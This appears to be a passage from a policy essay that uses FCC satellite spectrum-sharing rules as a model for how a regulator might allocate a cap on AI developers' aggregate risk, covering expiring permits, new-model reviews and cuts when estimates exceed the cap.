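American satellite licensing gives incumbents priority for a fixed time. The FCC considers applications for large constellations in groups called processing rounds. The space news outlet Payload counts four rounds between 2016 and 2021, with 43 applications in total.

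Systems in the same round have equal rights. If interference raises the noise in a receiver by more than 6% and the operators have no agreement, they divide the frequencies equally among their networks until the interference falls. A system from a later round must reach an agreement with the earlier operators or show that it will protect them. It may reduce an earlier system's average data rate by no more than 3%, and the time that a link is available by no more than 0.4 percentage points.

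The FCC's *Revising Spectrum Sharing Rules for Non-Geostationary Orbit, Fixed-Satellite Service Systems* (2023) set an end date for this protection. The FCC wanted to give operators a stable start because they had invested in thousands of satellites partly on the basis of who else was in their round. It expected them to need less stability as systems changed and some operators dropped out. FCC chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel said that permanent priority "shuts out would-be competitors" and discourages operators from moving to more efficient systems, according to RCR Wireless News' *FCC revamps satellite spectrum-sharing rules*.

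The FCC considered protection for six or fifteen years, according to Communications Daily's *Big Changes to NGSO Sharing Draft Order Considered Unlikely* (2023), and chose ten. After those ten years, both rounds share the frequencies equally.

The ten years begin with the first authorization in the later round, not with the incumbent's own license. If a new round has its first authorization in 2030, its members must protect systems from the 2016 round until 2040. The rule limits how long each newcomer waits, but an incumbent can keep its priority over new arrivals for much longer than ten years. The second of the four rounds opened in 2017, so no system from any of the four can lose its priority before 2027, and nobody yet knows how well equal sharing will work afterward.

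This starting point wouldn't work for an AI cap. A later satellite system can begin operating while it protects the earlier ones, but the AI regulator refuses E altogether. If E's waiting period began only when E received a permit, it would never begin. The period should run from the date of the incumbents' permits, or at the latest from E's application.

In July 2026 the FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) kept the ten-year period but changed what operators must do to get priority. Rounds for the busiest frequencies will open every year from January to October. Operators that choose to join must post a $10 million bond, which shrinks as they launch satellites and reaches zero at 90% of the constellation. They must also launch half of their satellites within six years and all of them within nine, and may lose their priority if they miss the six-year deadline, according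 to the National Law Review's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 3)* (2026).

The bond and the deadlines discourage companies from claiming room they won't use. SpaceX warned that annual rounds would attract speculative applications and force working systems to protect satellites that didn't exist. The FCC thought the bond and annual fees would prevent most of this. The rules also let a newcomer assume that an earlier operator has launched only half of its satellites, if that operator hasn't yet met its halfway deadline.

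An AI regulator could ask for a similar deposit on unused room, but $10 million would be far too little. At a profit of $10 per user, 0.10 percentage points of room is worth up to $1 billion a year to A. The deposit would have to reflect that value to stop A from claiming the room just to keep E out.

Operators that stay out of the rounds avoid the bond but get no priority, and they must be compatible with both existing and future systems. E could receive a comparable permit to use room the incumbents leave empty. If A were contributing only 0.35% of its permitted 0.40%, all five developers would fit exactly under the cap. But if A then returned to 0.40%, E would have to give up 0.05 percentage points, or half of its 100 million users. This might suit a research service that people can do without for a while, but not a hospital's main system.

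The FCC also lets a later system operate while the agency is still checking whether that system protects the earlier ones, as long as it causes no interference. This stops incumbents from delaying a competitor by objecting to everything it submits. For AI, a firm deadline for deciding objections would be safer than allowing operation during the review, because nobody can undo a cyberattack.

### AI permits that expire together

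If all the AI permits expire on the same day, no developer has to be last. Suppose each permit lasts six months. At renewal, the five developers state what they need, and the regulator divides the 1.00% among them by its chosen rule. A proportional cut, for example, would make room for E.

The cuts grow if more developers arrive and nobody improves its safeguards:

| Newcomers like E | Cut for every developer (%) | A's permit (% a year) |
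| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.8 | 0.381 |
| 2 | 13.0 | 0.348 |
| 5 | 31.0 | 0.276 |
| 10 | 48.7 | 0.205 |

After ten newcomers, A would have to halve its risk per user or turn away almost half its users. The regulator could protect A from a sudden change by promising that no permit will shrink by more than 10% at one renewal. If two newcomers applied together, the incumbents would need to give up 0.15 points to admit both at full size, more than 10% of their 0.95%. The regulator could instead admit one now, with a cut of about 5%, and the other at the next renewal six months later, with a cut of exactly 10% for everyone. A would know in advance the most it could lose at each renewal.

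A six-month term would be far too short for a power station or a satellite network, which may take years to build and decades to pay for itself. The default satellite license in the FCC's new rules lasts 20 years. AI developers often replace their main models within a year, so a permit for one model doesn't need to last much longer than that. Their data centers last longer, but the owners can use them for other models or rent them out. Renewal would also fit with the assessments that some companies already make, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports.

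Regular rounds would also give E less reason to skip its last safety tests, because missing a deadline would delay it by six months instead of keeping it out for good.

Short permits can discourage investment in safeguards. A safeguard that takes two years to pay for itself is a poor investment if, when the permit is renewed, the regulator may take back the room it created. Suppose A cuts its contribution from 0.40% to 0.30%. If its next permit is for 0.30%, A has paid for the improvement and gained no room to grow. The regulator could instead let A keep half of that room for the next two years. The remaining 0.05 percentage points, added to the existing headroom, would be enough for E.

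People who depend on A also need some continuity, even though they may not care which version of the model they use. Renewal should therefore be routine for a developer that meets current safety standards, apart from the limited cut for newcomers. C would have to improve its safeguards to qualify. But expiry can't end the risk from models whose weights are already public.

### New models as new applications

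A major new model can change a developer's risk partway through a permit, so the regulator would also have to treat the model's release as a new application. If A wanted to raise its contribution from 0.40% to 0.46% with a stronger model, its old priority would cover only the 0.40%. A's application for the extra 0.06 points would compete with E's for the 0.05 points of headroom.

But if only new models trigger a review, developers have a reason to keep old ones, as the owners of exempt power plants did. The fixed expiry date removes that reason, because C must renew its permit whether or not it replaces its model.

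If an operator in an FCC processing round amends its pending application to ask for more satellites, higher power or a different orbit, the application usually gets a new filing date and may move to a later round. It can keep its place if the change resolves conflicts with other systems without creating new ones. Similarly, an AI developer could keep its priority when it replaces a model with a safer one, and lose priority only for the added risk when the new model is more dangerous.

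The regulator would have to compare each model with the last one it approved, not with the latest update. Ten updates that each raised A's risk by 1% might all look minor, but together they would raise A's contribution by 10.5%, from 0.40% to 0.442%, and use almost all of the headroom.

### When the total is already over the cap

An incumbent's estimated risk can also rise when nobody new has applied. Suppose assessors find new evidence and raise A's estimated contribution from 0.40% to 0.60%. The four incumbents' total is then 1.15%, which is 0.15 percentage points over the cap. A could reduce its risk to the 0.40% in its permit, reduce it just enough to bring the total back to the cap, or share that smaller reduction with the other three.

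| Developer | New estimate (% a year) | A returns to its permit | A alone removes the excess | All cut in proportion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.522 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.261 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.130 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.087 |
| Total | 1.15 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Users turned away (millions) | 0 | 133 | 100 | 91 |

The last row assumes that developers can reduce their risk only by turning users away. The proportional cut affects slightly fewer people, because C and D pose more risk per user than A. But it rewards A for having had its risk underestimated. A would end up with 0.522%, well above its original permit, while B, C and D would lose some of their permitted risk although nothing about them had changed.

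The proportional cut would also discourage the other developers from looking for mistakes. If B reported evidence that A was more dangerous than its permit allowed, B would lose 13% of its own permit. If A alone had to make the cut, B would have a reason to report the evidence, since the cut would hurt only its competitor. B might exaggerate, though, so independent assessors would still have to check its evidence.

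Which developer should reduce its risk depends on why the estimate changed. If A weakened its safeguards, grew faster than its permit allowed or hid evidence, it should return to 0.40%. If the assessors made an honest mistake about A, A could have more time and reduce its risk only to 0.45%. A developer that reports its own error could get the same treatment, which would give developers less reason to hide bad news.

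The cause of a higher estimate may also affect every developer. Suppose assessors raised A's estimate because the number of capable cybercriminals is 50% higher than they had thought. The same correction would apply to B, C and D, and the total would be 1.425%, not 1.15%. A proportional cut of about 30% for all four would then be reasonable, because the mistake wasn't specific to A. The regulator should therefore check the other estimates before it makes A bear the whole cut.

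The regulator shouldn't wait for certainty, though. If the typical error in each estimate is still a fifth and the errors are independent, there is about an 86% chance that the true total is above the cap. The chance was about two in three when the regulator refused E at an estimated 1.05%. If it was cautious enough to refuse E, it can't reasonably ignore the stronger evidence about A.

When the total risk exceeds the limit, the regulator should immediately stop every incumbent from increasing its contribution until the excess ends. If B's contribution grew by a tenth while the others argued about the cuts, the total would rise by another 0.03 points. While A works on a permanent solution, it could suspend its most dangerous functions for users whose identity it hasn't checked. The satellite rules are a precedent for temporary limits that begin automatically. Under them, operators without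 an agreement must divide their frequencies for as long as the interference stays too high. If nobody knew which developer had caused an excess, a proportional cut could also begin automatically and last until assessors found out.

The deadline for the permanent cut matters because the public bears the extra risk until it is made. If the total stays at 1.15% for six months, people face about 0.075 percentage points more risk than the cap allowed in that time. To keep the risk for the whole year at 1.00%, the developers would have to hold the total at 0.85% for the other six months. A could achieve this alone by cutting its contribution to 0.30%, half its new estimate. If that would disrupt too many users, the regulator could offset the excess over the next two years by holding the total at about 0.96%.
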